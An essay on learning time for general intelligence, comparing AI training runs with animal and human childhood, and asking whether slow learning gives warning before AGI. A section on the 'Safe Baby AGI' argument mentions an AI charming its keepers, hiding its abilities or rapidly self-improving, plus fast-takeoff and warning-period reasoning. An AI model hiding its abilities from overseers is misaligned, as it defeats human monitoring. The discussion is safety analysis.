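# How much learning time general intelligence needs: evidence from biology and machine learning

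## What learning time means and why it bears on warning

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level or above. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has this ability, though authors disagree about how capable the system must be. Humans are the one example everybody accepts, and they take about two decades to become fully competent. That slowness may be common to all general intelligence or specific to humans. The answer matters for AI safety because, if any capable mind has to learn for many years, people could watch an AGI develop and would have years to prepare.

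Current AI systems learn on a very different schedule. In 2025 the Chinese company Meituan trained a language model, LongCat-Flash, on more than 20 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word.) A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 100,000 years to read that much. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) states that Meituan finished the training within 30 days, on tens of thousands of chips. The model's learning time therefore depends on whether one counts the days the training took or the time a person would need to read the same text.

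### Four quantities

Experience is the data or interaction a learner takes in, measured in words, tokens, frames, games or hours. Computation is the arithmetic the learner performs on that experience, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Subjective time is how long the experience would last if one learner lived through it at human speed. Calendar time, or wall-clock time, is how much time passes in the world while the learning happens.

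| | A human childhood | LongCat-Flash's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Two decades of sights, sounds, speech and action | More than 20 trillion tokens |
| Computation | Very roughly 10^24 FLOP | Roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Subjective time | About 20 years | More than 100,000 years of reading |
| Calendar time | About 20 years | Under 30 days |

A rule of thumb puts the machine's computation at 6 FLOP per token for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses on that token. LongCat-Flash uses about 27 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6 × 27 billion × 20 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The brain's figure is much less certain. Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* traces it to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second and multiplied by 30 years. Brains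 don't do floating-point arithmetic, and Cotra gave this "lifetime anchor" only 5% weight as a guide to when transformative AI would arrive.

Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the child and the language model did similar amounts of computation, but the calendar time they took differs by a factor of more than 200. Other models have used much more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 500 times Cotra's figure for a person.

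Subjective time and calendar time are the same in a human life, which is probably why people confuse them, but they can differ for a program. Suppose a program needs a million practice flights to learn to land a glider. Each flight would take a human pilot ten minutes, so the program needs ten million minutes of subjective time, or about 19 years. But it practises in a simulator that runs ten times faster than real time, on a thousand computers at once, and the copies pool what they learn. Each computer runs a thousand one-minute flights, so the program learns to land a glider in about 17 hours of calendar time. A single computer would use the same amount of computation to run the million flights, but would take nearly two years.

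The example works only because the copies can share what they learn. If a pilot could learn from each flight only after absorbing the one before, the extra computers would not help. This is serial learning, in which the steps must happen one after another.

Real training runs are much like the glider program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on building good behaviour into a model from the start of training, describes a model with 3 billion parameters that trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 hours. The run used 160 chips and about 6,300 chip-hours, so one chip at the same rate would have needed almost nine months. A commenter under Byrnes's post makes the same point about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. It trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played in parallel, each at an unremarkable pace of about a twentieth of a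 second per turn.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights. To train a language model, engineers show it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. They then score it with a number called the loss. For a single token the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.7 if the model gave it an even chance, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. Calculus shows, for each weight, which way to move it so that the loss falls. In the simplest version of the method, each weight *w* becomes

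*w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the average loss over a batch of text and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then the computer takes the next batch and repeats the process. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar or a fact of history. The model picks these up insofar as they help with prediction.

Trinity Large, the model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), trained on 17 trillion tokens, in batches of about 100 million tokens at first and 134 million later. That comes to roughly 139,000 sequential updates, with the work within each update running in parallel on 2,048 chips. Pretraining took 33 days, Lucas Atkins of the company Arcee told VentureBeat. The same experience would probably have taken two or three months on the previous generation of chips.

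All of this describes pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model usually learns by predicting very large amounts of text or other data. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to take actions that scored well.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used all three for its largest V4 model. The company pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens. It then made separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning on examples from each field followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, recent gains in ability come increasingly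 from such later refinement. A count of pretraining tokens therefore leaves out part of what a current model has learned from.

A prior is whatever assumptions, wiring or knowledge a learner has before a given stretch of learning begins. A learner with a good prior may need little new experience to reach a given level of skill, which researchers call high sample efficiency. Trinity Large began with random weights, so its prior was weak, consisting mainly of the structure its designers had chosen. Meituan's engineers instead grew LongCat-Flash from a partly trained model half its size, and got better results than with the conventional random start. A model fresh from pretraining starts fine-tuning with a very strong prior. We therefore can't say how much experience a model or a newborn child needed to learn something without first saying where the counting starts.

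### From a long childhood to a long warning

Spelled out, the hope that a slow-learning AGI would give people plenty of notice rests on four premises.

1. Capable minds need much learning.
2. In machines, this learning also takes years of calendar time.
3. The half-grown stages are recognisable.
4. Someone able to act sees them.

If all four hold, people who can do something about AGI will have years in which to do it. The argument fails if any one of them fails, and that makes it weaker than it looks. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and thought them independent, should give the whole set only about 41%. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The research that leads up to the first good learner might itself be slow and public.)

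The human case most directly supports the premise that general intelligence needs much learning, and the huge number of tokens used to train language models seems to support it too. But a strong enough prior could undercut this premise, because a machine that started with most of what a twenty-year-old knows would have little learning left to observe.

Current practice challenges the argument most on calendar time. An Epoch staff member wrote in a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that large runs often took up to 90 days around the time of Meta's Llama 3 (2024). Training time at the frontier has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI also calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. Methods and chips keep improving during a run, so beyond a certain length a company does better to wait and start with better ones. Atkins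 had the same worry about a slower run for Trinity Large, because by the end of it "we're in a completely new generation of models".

The nine-month limit is economic, however, and its 90% interval runs from about six to fourteen months. It assumes that progress continues at its past rate and that a shorter run is possible. A company whose only route to AGI was a three-year run might well pay for it.

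Even if a training run takes years, it gives warning only if someone can examine the half-trained system and understand what it will become. We can do this with toddlers because we have seen others grow into adults, but nobody has yet watched a system develop into an AGI. Sirovatka and colleagues used an alarm that went off if no training step finished within three minutes, which is a good way to catch a broken chip but doesn't measure what the model can do.

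Even a telling sign helps only if it reaches someone who can respond. VentureBeat reported that Arcee published a copy of Trinity Large saved after 10 trillion tokens of training, but released it at the same time as the finished model, so outsiders could not examine the earlier version first.

### Turing, Chiang and the baby AGI

The idea of educating a machine like a child is about as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In the paper that proposed the imitation game (now better known as the Turing test), the British mathematician Alan Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. Based on his own working speed, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might fill that storage by hand in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state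 at birth, its education and its other experience, so one might write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. But he also allowed for a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, which would now be called a much stronger prior.

Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that the work of educating the machine would be "much the same as for the human child". He was describing the amount of teaching and did not convert it into years. In the same section he noted that machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this speed as a margin of safety against losses elsewhere, and did not conclude that a machine could complete a child's schooling in a week.

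Turing also pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied, so the teacher needs a richer channel, such as language. This is still a fair account of why reinforcement learning can need so much practice. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Anyone who counts on recognising an AGI partway through its learning has to hope that this partial prediction is good enough.

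Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) makes a strong claim about how long learning must take. Its character Ana spends years raising Jax, a digital creature. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, she concludes that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to make, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

This argument treats an amount of experience as an amount of calendar time. No shorter file can replace an incompressible file, yet a fast computer still reads it faster than a slow computer does. If Ana is right, Jax needs all twenty years' worth of experience, but it doesn't follow that getting it must take twenty calendar years. Jax is tied to the human calendar because much of his experience consists of dealing with Ana, who can't be sped up. The same limit would apply to a machine that had to learn mainly from living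 people, but not to one that could learn from books or simulators.

Safety researchers then saw an AI's childhood as a reason for hope. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that any practical AGI would have to start in a fairly harmless, baby-like state, since hand-coding an adult's knowledge is nearly impossible. It would begin with no experience and only the resources people gave it, and it could not yet charm its keepers or hide its abilities. Its keepers should therefore easily notice if it were rapidly improving itself, gathering resources or picking up dangerous skills, and they would let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

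This argument supports the last two premises, that the early stages are recognisable and that someone in a position to act is watching. It assumes that developers are attentive and willing to stop. Bieger and colleagues argue that no single step leads from harmless to catastrophic, which leaves room to intervene, but they promise little about how much calendar time that allows. They also say the system's childhood could end abruptly once it can read and access the internet, because it could then acquire vast amounts of knowledge if its hardware and software allow.

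### When the clock starts

The warning period is the time between the first widely recognised sign that a line of AI could reach human level and the arrival of AI that does. The sign must be widely recognised because one that only a single laboratory understands gives nobody else time to prepare.

Authors measure learning time from different starting points, so their figures are often not comparable. Bieger and colleagues count the useful time from when developers switch on the baby AI. The "fast takeoff" they argue against begins much later, when an AI that is already roughly human-level improves immensely within seconds, hours or days. The takeoff starts at about the point where the warning period ends. Someone could therefore consistently expect ten years of warning before a takeoff that lasts days, or almost no warning before a slow one.

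The warning period can also begin before the system that becomes the AGI exists. Turing did not expect to find a good "child machine" at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another, in a process like evolution but faster. If AGI is developed this way, the earlier, less capable machines are part of the warning, provided that people recognise them as precursors of the one that succeeds. The warning period could then last years even if the final machine needed only a month of training.

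## Length of childhood across species

Humans are the most intelligent mammals and among the slowest to mature. If more intelligent species generally took longer to mature, that would be some evidence that capable minds need a long time to learn. Biologists have looked for this pattern mainly by comparing brain size with life history, which covers how long a species' gestation lasts, when its young are weaned, when it first breeds and how long it lives.

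Species differ enormously in their age at maturity, though the figures depend a lot on the milestone.

| Species | Milestone | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Sexual maturity | 25–33 days |
| Rat | Sexual maturity | About 33–40 days |
| Pig | Sexual maturity | 5–6 months |
| Shallow-water octopus | Death, soon after breeding once | 1–2 years |
| Orangutan | Adult number of wrist bones | About 1.5 years |
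| Chimpanzee | Adult number of wrist bones | About 4.7 years |
| Human | Adult number of wrist bones | About 11 years |
| Human | Puberty | About 11.5 years |

The figures for mice, rats, pigs and human puberty come from *Preterm pigs for preterm birth research*, and those for octopuses from *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*. Charvet, Ofori and colleagues (2023) counted the wrist bones on X-rays and CT scans for *Transcription, structure, and organoids translate time across the lifespan of humans*.

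A single milestone can give a misleading picture of how fast a species develops. Apes' wrist bones develop early, which Charvet and colleagues link to the way apes walk on their hands, but an eighteen-month-old orangutan is still a nursing infant. The researchers combined 573 time points from genes, anatomy and behaviour in nine primate species and found that a human in the mid-thirties matched a chimpanzee in the mid-twenties. By that measure, humans develop and age about 1.4 times more slowly than chimpanzees, compared with an estimate of 2.3 times based on wrist bones alone.

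### How biologists compare species

Big animals have big brains and also grow up slowly, so a raw comparison of brain size with age at maturity would mostly rediscover body size. Biologists therefore fit an equation such as

log(brain mass) = *a* + *b* · log(body mass) + *c* · log(age at first breeding) + error

If *c* is above zero, then among species of the same body mass, the late breeders tend to have larger brains.

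Shared ancestry is a subtler problem, because related species may not be independent cases. Suppose a researcher compares ten species of monkeys and apes, all with large brains and late maturity, with ten species of rodents that have small brains and mature early. The primates may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and the rodents from another, in which case the twenty species amount to little more than a single comparison.

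Researchers usually correct for shared ancestry with phylogenetic regression. This method uses the family tree to estimate how similar each pair of species should be through ancestry alone, and treats close relatives as only partly independent evidence. A parameter called λ sets the strength of the correction. When λ is 0, the method treats the species as unrelated. When λ is 1, it assumes that traits drifted randomly along the branches of the tree, so that species resemble each other in proportion to the history they share.

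### Brain size and age at maturity

Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, applied this method to data on 128 species of placental mammal (nearly all mammals other than marsupials are placental). They estimated λ at 0.79 in the basic model of adult brain size, so ancestry mattered a good deal.

As expected, for a given body size, species with larger brains first bred later. Data for this test were available for just over 80 species, and the result converts to a partial correlation of about 0.32, so age at first breeding accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in brain size that body size doesn't explain.

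Barton and Capellini then added the time that mothers spend on pregnancy and nursing to the analysis. This time had its own clear link with brain size, and including it reduced the partial correlation between brain size and age at first breeding to about 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The correlation with lifespan also became indistinguishable from zero. The juvenile period, from weaning to sexual maturity, had no significant link with brain size even before this adjustment.

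The proposed explanation is that large brains take a long time to grow and mothers supply most of the energy. This fits well with the findings that brain size at birth correlated with the length of pregnancy but not of nursing, while brain growth after birth correlated with the length of nursing but not of pregnancy.

Late maturity may still have a separate connection with brain size, despite the fall from 0.32 to 0.17. Species with long pregnancies also tend to nurse for longer and breed later, so the effects of the three are hard to tell apart with 80-odd species. But the result weakens the case for treating the correlation as a measure of learning time, because the part of childhood with the weakest connection to brain size is the period after weaning, when a young mammal has to feed itself.

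Primates may be different. *Evolutionary Relationship Between Life History and Brain Growth in Anthropoid Primates* (Barrickman, 2008) reconstructed how brains and bodies grow in thirteen species of monkeys and apes, including humans, and compared this with long-term studies of the same species in the wild. In species whose brains grew more, either by growing faster or for longer, juveniles' bodies grew more slowly and maturity came later.

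Barrickman concluded from data on thirteen species that brain growth sets the pace of primate lives. A rival theory attributes that pace to death rates, since a species that loses few of its young to predators or hunger can mature late, whatever its brain is like. The sample is small for deciding between the two theories, especially when it includes a species as extreme as humans.

### Growing time and learning time

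An animal that takes ten years to reach adult size has ten years to learn, even if it could have learnt the same things in two. Age at maturity is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time a species needs to learn its adult skills than to an estimate of that time. It also doesn't measure how much experience the animal took in during those years.

Birds help to separate the effects of growth and learning on the length of childhood. In *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), an essay reviewing many earlier comparisons, van Schaik, Song and colleagues note that birds finish growing both brain and body very early, sometimes years before they first breed. They infer that the time needed to learn skills such as handling food and recognising predators limits how early a bird can become an adult. An earlier draft of the essay, *The brain's bootstrapping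 problem and its consequences*, adds that birds reach adult levels of these skills at about the age when they first breed.

This is better evidence for a learning requirement than the mammal data, because growth can't explain the delay. It isn't decisive, since a young bird may be waiting for a mate or a territory and could practise in the meantime.

Having more to learn may not fully explain why larger-brained primates mature late. As adults, they master more complex ways of handling food than smaller-brained species do, but they also learn each simple technique at a later age. If they matured late only because they had more to learn, we would expect them to learn the simple techniques at the same age as smaller-brained species, or even earlier. Instead, their whole development seems to run more slowly.

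The essay's main argument is that large-brained species need parents who can provide food, because a growing brain uses a lot of energy well before the young animal is good at feeding itself. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,176 bird species by Griesser and colleagues, in which longer parental feeding was strongly associated with larger adult brains. Once the analysis controlled for parental feeding, measures of how mentally demanding a bird's life is, such as the size of its social group, had almost no connection with brain size. The exceptions were habits that directly affect a bird's energy supply, such as long-distance migration. These results don't rule out a role for learning, because parental feeding also gives the young a safe period in which to practise.

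All these studies measure brain size, which is only a stand-in for cognitive ability. It is a reasonable one, since van Schaik and colleagues report that larger-brained species tend to be better at learning and at controlling their impulses, and more inventive in finding food. But the studies of maturity correct for body size, so they use relative brain size, which may not be the best measure. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control, while relative brain size did so only weakly.

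Even two solid correlations don't add up to a third. Suppose that age at maturity correlates with brain size at 0.32, and brain size correlates with scores on cognitive tests at 0.5. For correlations *r* and *s*, the correlation between the two outer variables can lie anywhere in the range

*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

which here runs from −0.66 to 0.98. In principle, the late-maturing species could be the ones that do worse on the tests. To find out, researchers have to compare maturity with test scores directly, and few species have taken the same tests at several ages.

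### Is human childhood a stretched version of the mammalian schedule?

If other mammals go through the same stages as humans in less time, human slowness might be mostly a matter of scale. A long-running project called Translating Time lines up the brain development of different species to check. Its model covers 271 events in 18 mammals, such as the appearance of a type of nerve cell, the completion of a pathway, the opening of the eyes or the first steps. Leaving aside two small adjustments, the model has the form

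ln(days since conception) = *A* + *B* × event score

The event score runs from 0 for the earliest event to 1 for the latest and is the same for all species. *A* describes when a species starts, and *B* describes how slowly it proceeds. Both vary between species, although the marsupials share one value of *B*. Predicted and observed dates correlate at 0.99, and the typical error is about 10% of the date. Among the placental mammals, *B* correlates with adult brain size at 0.89, so species with larger brains tend to proceed more slowly.

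Humans go through much the same sequence of events as mice, but because the equation uses logarithms, the ratio of human to mouse timing changes over the course of development. The earliest event comes about 8.5 days after conception in a mouse and 24 days in a human, a ratio of less than 3. The latest comes after 57 days in a mouse and 979 days in a human, by which point the ratio has grown to about 17.

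The model stops at about day 979, shortly before a child's second birthday. *Brain Plasticity in Humans and Model Systems* explains that it stops there because abrupt changes, which are easy to match between species, become rare later on. The model doesn't cover the other eighteen years or so of development. Researchers have since added gradual changes to cover later life, and *Cat brains age like humans* (2026) reports that humans and chimpanzees take relatively longer to reach adulthood than cats and mice do. Human development therefore appears to follow a stretched mammalian schedule until about age two and to be stretched further after that.

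Chimpanzees share much of this extra stretching. According to *Translating time*, a 2025 review, humans take only slightly longer to develop than chimpanzees. Such a modest difference in time probably doesn't explain most of the difference in the two species' adult abilities. More likely, humans learn far more in each year, or start with a brain that learns more from the same experience.

Data on 140 placental mammals give only limited support to the popular idea that children take so long to mature because human babies are born unfinished. A newborn human's brain is slightly less than 25% of its adult size. This is the lowest figure among the 44 primates in the sample, which average 40–50%, but it is close to the average for rodents and carnivores. Humans also evolved towards a low percentage faster than any other species in the sample, relative to what random drift would produce.

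A human newborn's brain is a small fraction of its adult size mostly because the adult brain is so large. Human newborns don't have unusually small brains for primates, and human pregnancy is, if anything, slightly longer than it was in the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees.

A human would need about seven more months in the womb to be born with the same percentage of adult brain size as a chimpanzee. Matching the chimpanzee's stage of brain development at birth, as estimated by the event model, would take a pregnancy of about 10.7 months, which is less than two months longer than it is now. The model also implies that only 13 of 215 brain events moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Nearly all 13 mark the start of myelination, in which nerve fibres gain a fatty coating that speeds up their signals.

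Newborn chimpanzees and humans also behave similarly. In their first 30 days, captive chimpanzees differed from human babies on only one of the 25 traits in a standard newborn assessment, muscle tone. Human children therefore develop slowly for some reason other than starting far behind other apes.

### Quick learners and slow developers

Ravens are the best-known case of an intelligent animal that grows up fast. For *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues hand-raised eight ravens and tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. They adapted tests originally designed to compare apes with children. In some, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then swapped the cups. In others, a bird had to pick the larger of two amounts of food, tell from a rattle which cup held a peanut, or follow a pointing finger.

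The ravens' skills were fully developed at four months. Before they were adults, they performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, cause and effect, communication, learning from a demonstration, and reading an experimenter's gaze and intentions. The reported similarities don't include the spatial tasks, such as keeping track of the cups.

Eight birds is a small sample, and one stopped taking part during the second round. The same birds took the tests repeatedly, which could have improved their later results but can't explain how well they did at four months.

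A bigger reservation is that the tests are not very hard. On the original version, chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children did about equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did better on the social ones. Matching a great ape on these tests is therefore far from matching an adult human. The comparison does show that a raven can acquire some toddler-level skills within months.

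Part of the explanation may be that ravens have little brain to grow. Songbirds (which include ravens) and parrots have about twice as many nerve cells as primates with brains of the same size, so a small bird brain can do a lot. But brain size can't fully explain how fast ravens develop, because parrots are also known for their intelligence and develop much more slowly. Pika and colleagues cite a study that compared ravens with a parrot and eleven mammals on the abilities psychologists use to chart infant development. The pattern of development was much the same in all of them, but ravens developed markedly faster.

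Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence requires a long upbringing. Some use tools, solve problems and find their way around complicated habitats, and cuttlefish can make decisions with the future in mind, according to *To know or not to know*. Yet many live only a year or two and die after breeding once. Parents give hatchlings little or no care, and older members of the species may eat them. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of the 79 species they studied.

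Basava and colleagues read 3,933 papers to collect data on those 79 species. For a given body size, species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that live in groups did not have larger brains than solitary ones (estimate −0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17). This suggests that a rich, complex habitat can favour a large brain even in species with little social life. The study is less informative about learning time, because records of age at maturity were too patchy to test reliably whether larger-brained cephalopods take longer to mature.

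The theory that Basava and colleagues set out to test predicts that an animal that learns by trial and error should start using what it knows sooner than one that learns from others. It has no stock of other animals' knowledge to absorb, so it gains less from a long period of learning. If that is right, a long childhood most benefits species with plenty to learn from their elders.

A short life might even favour better learning. Biologists have usually assumed that learning benefits an animal only if it lives long enough to use what it learns. Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, simulated animals that could reach some of their food only by learning how, and found that short lives could select for greater learning ability, because an animal with little time has to learn quickly or miss that food. The simulation shows that evolution could work this way, but not that it did so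 in octopuses.

Many animals also develop slowly without being known for intelligence. The brain of the fat-tailed dunnart, a mouse-sized marsupial, is about as large as a mouse's but takes 131 days from conception to reach 80% of its adult size, compared with 49 days for a mouse's. Periodical cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground before they become adults. Greenland sharks probably don't breed until they are about 150 years old.

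Ravens and octopuses show that problem-solving and tool use don't require a long childhood. But none of these animals has general intelligence, so they can't show that a mind with it could grow up just as fast. Humans are the only species that has it, and they fit the mammalian pattern poorly. In Barton and Capellini's data, human brain growth after birth is about three standard deviations above what body size and nursing time would predict.

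## Why human childhood is slow

Children may take two decades to grow up because they have so much to learn, or something else may keep them small that long and incidentally give them time to learn. Both explanations fit the length of childhood, but they make different predictions. If learning sets the pace, children who miss practice should fall behind, and the skills that are hardest to learn should come last. If growth sets the pace, performance should improve with body size, and extra practice should make little difference.

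### Embodied capital

*A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) makes the best-known case that childhood is slow because children need time to learn. It argues that our ancestors came to depend on nourishing foods that are hard to get, such as large game. Getting them takes strength, coordination and knowledge, which anthropologists call embodied capital because a young person invests effort in building them and benefits later. Children produce little food while they learn, so adults who have finished learning feed them from their surplus.

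The theory also ties learning to long life. Suppose an animal that starts breeding at age α produces *V*(α) a year from then on, and faces a constant yearly death rate *M*. Its chance of surviving to α is e^(−*M*α), so its expected lifetime output is proportional to e^(−*M*α) · *V*(α). This is greatest when

*V*′(α) / *V*(α) = *M*

An animal should put off breeding as long as another year of preparation raises its output by a bigger percentage than its risk of dying that year.

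According to Kaplan and colleagues, a wild chimpanzee aged 15 can expect to live another 15 years, and a human forager of the same age another 39. If death rates were constant, the annual death rate *M* would be about 6.7% for the chimpanzee and 2.6% for the human. An extra year of preparation that adds 4% to later output is therefore worthwhile for a human but not for a chimpanzee. The rival theories disagree about whether the gain comes from a better-trained brain or a bigger body, but the formula gives the same result either way.

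Kaplan and colleagues supported the theory with records of food production among three foraging peoples, the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza. By age 15, children had eaten more than 25% of the calories they would eat in their lives but had produced less than 5% of the calories they would produce. Young chimpanzees, by contrast, find nearly all their own food once they are weaned.

More recent evidence suggests that children are less dependent. Researchers who followed Hadza children on their trips, instead of only weighing what they brought back to camp, found that the children often got more calories in a day than an adult needs. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, cites this result and the newer studies of hunting as reasons the theory may need modifying.

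### How long hunting takes to learn

In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) combined about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. They estimated that the average hunter's skill peaks at 33. The average peak ranged from 24 at two sites to 45 at another, but it always came after physical maturity.

Hunters come close to their maximum skill long before they reach it, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. The average hunter has 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and doesn't fall below that level until after 56. The early part of the curve is the least certain. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, point out that only 7% of the observations came from people under 20, and 0.2% from children under ten.

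In a smaller study, *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006) examined the parts of hunting separately. They interviewed 59 men and boys in two communities of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who farm and forage. The interviews covered 420 trips and 654 kills.

| Measure | Age at peak |
|---|---|
| Noticing signs of animals, such as tracks and sounds | Mid-20s |
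| Bodily strength | 29 |
| Encountering the animals themselves | 37 |
| Killing them | 39 |
| Calories per hour of hunting | About 45 |

Success at shooting arrows at a fixed target rose with body weight. Skill at the harder parts of hunting kept improving, and Gurven and colleagues conclude that these parts can take ten to twenty years to learn after a man reaches adult size.

The estimate of how much improvement comes from learning depends on the measure of body size. Age accounted for 78% of the rise in encounters with animals between the ages of 10 and 40 when compared with strength, but only 17% when compared with weight. Age and weight rise together (correlation 0.73), so a sample this small can't separate their effects cleanly. Age is also only a stand-in for experience, which the study didn't measure directly.

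The long learning curve, even if real, doesn't explain the long childhood. Men whose hunting improves until 45 have usually been adults with families for two decades by then, so people can evidently finish learning as adults. The theory has to explain why adulthood starts at about 20 rather than 12, which requires knowing how quickly children improve.

Pretelli and colleagues pooled published data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. On average, a five-year-old brought in about 20% as much food as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about 50%. Children reached adult levels early for fruit and later for tubers and game, as the embodied capital theory predicts.

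To compare foods, Pretelli and colleagues assumed that returns rise in proportion to skill^η. If η is 1, doubling a forager's skill doubles the returns, and if η is 2, it quadruples them. They estimated an 89% probability that η is higher for tubers than for fruit, and an 86% probability that it is higher for game than for fruit. But "skill" in this model covers everything that improves with age, including strength, and they say that children gain it through "an unknown combination of learning and growing".

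### Does practice or body size hold children back?

The most direct way to test whether foraging skills take years to learn is to compare children who have had different amounts of practice. Anthropologists did this with the Hadza of Tanzania, paying them to take part in tests of digging, archery and tree climbing. Children who had spent years away at boarding school dug tubers and hit targets as well as children who had always lived in the bush. Men and women were equally efficient at digging, though they spend very different amounts of time doing it. Among those willing to climb a baobab tree, which is dangerous, ability didn't change with age.

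These results count against the idea that children need twenty years of practice at such tasks. But they don't cover finding and killing prey, the skills that improved latest among the Tsimane. The children who had been to school may also have caught up quickly after they came home. That would still be a problem for the theory, since a skill people can learn quickly doesn't need a long childhood.

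On Mer, an island in the Torres Strait off Australia, children reached adult efficiency sooner at fishing with lines and spears than at collecting shellfish. The theory predicted the opposite, because fishing is hard to learn and shellfish collecting is fairly easy. Shellfish collecting probably took longer because it depends more on size and strength. Gurven and colleagues note that comparisons like this one could be biased if children forage only in good conditions while adults also forage in bad ones, because the children would then look closer to adult ability than they are.

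These studies had no separate measure of each child's knowledge. Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023) included one in *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*. On the island of Pemba, they tested people's knowledge of local plants and animals, measured their height and grip strength, and observed 63 foragers on 370 trips. Returns from trapping rose more slowly with age than returns from shellfish, which fits the theory, but the researchers detected no effect of individual knowledge on either.

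This evidence against learning is weaker than it looks. Only 31 of the 724 snares caught anything, so there is little data for telling good trappers from bad ones. The children also foraged in groups, so a child who knew little could follow a friend who knew more.

The field tests suggest that children learn a great deal, but that lack of practice is often not what limits them. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether learning to hunt and gather takes 20 years. Children can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals by the end of late childhood, but big-game hunting and the most complex toolmaking come much later.

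### Childhood as a time to explore

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work OpenEvo's *Childhood, teaching, learning* introduces to students, sees childhood as a protected time for exploring. Counting calories may miss this purpose. Any learner faces a trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. A forager who always visits the best patch she knows will eat today, but she'll never find a better one. A child whom other people feed can try things that usually fail and still eat.

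Programmers often build the same order into computer searches. The program makes large, random jumps at first and smaller ones later, so that it doesn't settle on the first decent answer it finds.

On this account, children should be inefficient foragers who notice possibilities that adults miss. The field tests can't really check this, because they reward people for exploiting what they already know. But if the account is right, a child's low output is a poor guide to how fast the child is learning. The account explains why a learner might benefit from exploring before settling down, but not how long the exploring must last, since the same reasoning would apply to a childhood of five years or twenty.

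### The cost of feeding a child's brain

Human children grow very slowly in the years before puberty. Kaplan and colleagues describe mammalian growth with the equation

d*w*/d*t* = *A* · *w*^0.75

where *w* is weight in kilograms, *t* is time in years and *A* is a growth constant. *A* is about 1 for most mammals, 0.4 for primates on average, and only 0.2 for forager children between five and ten. The equation gives a 20-kilogram child a gain of about 1.9 kilograms a year, compared with 9.5 for a typical mammal of the same weight.

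One explanation is that the brain uses the energy the body would need to grow faster. Kuzawa and colleagues tested this in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), using existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. Consumption peaked in childhood, when it equaled 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its total daily energy needs. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the body grew most slowly at the ages when the brain's demand was highest, and that growth sped up in proportion as that demand fell, until puberty.

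Older figures would fit this explanation badly, because they put the brain's share of the body's energy use highest in infancy, when children grow fast. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development, gives that share as roughly 87% of resting metabolism in newborns and 44% at age five.

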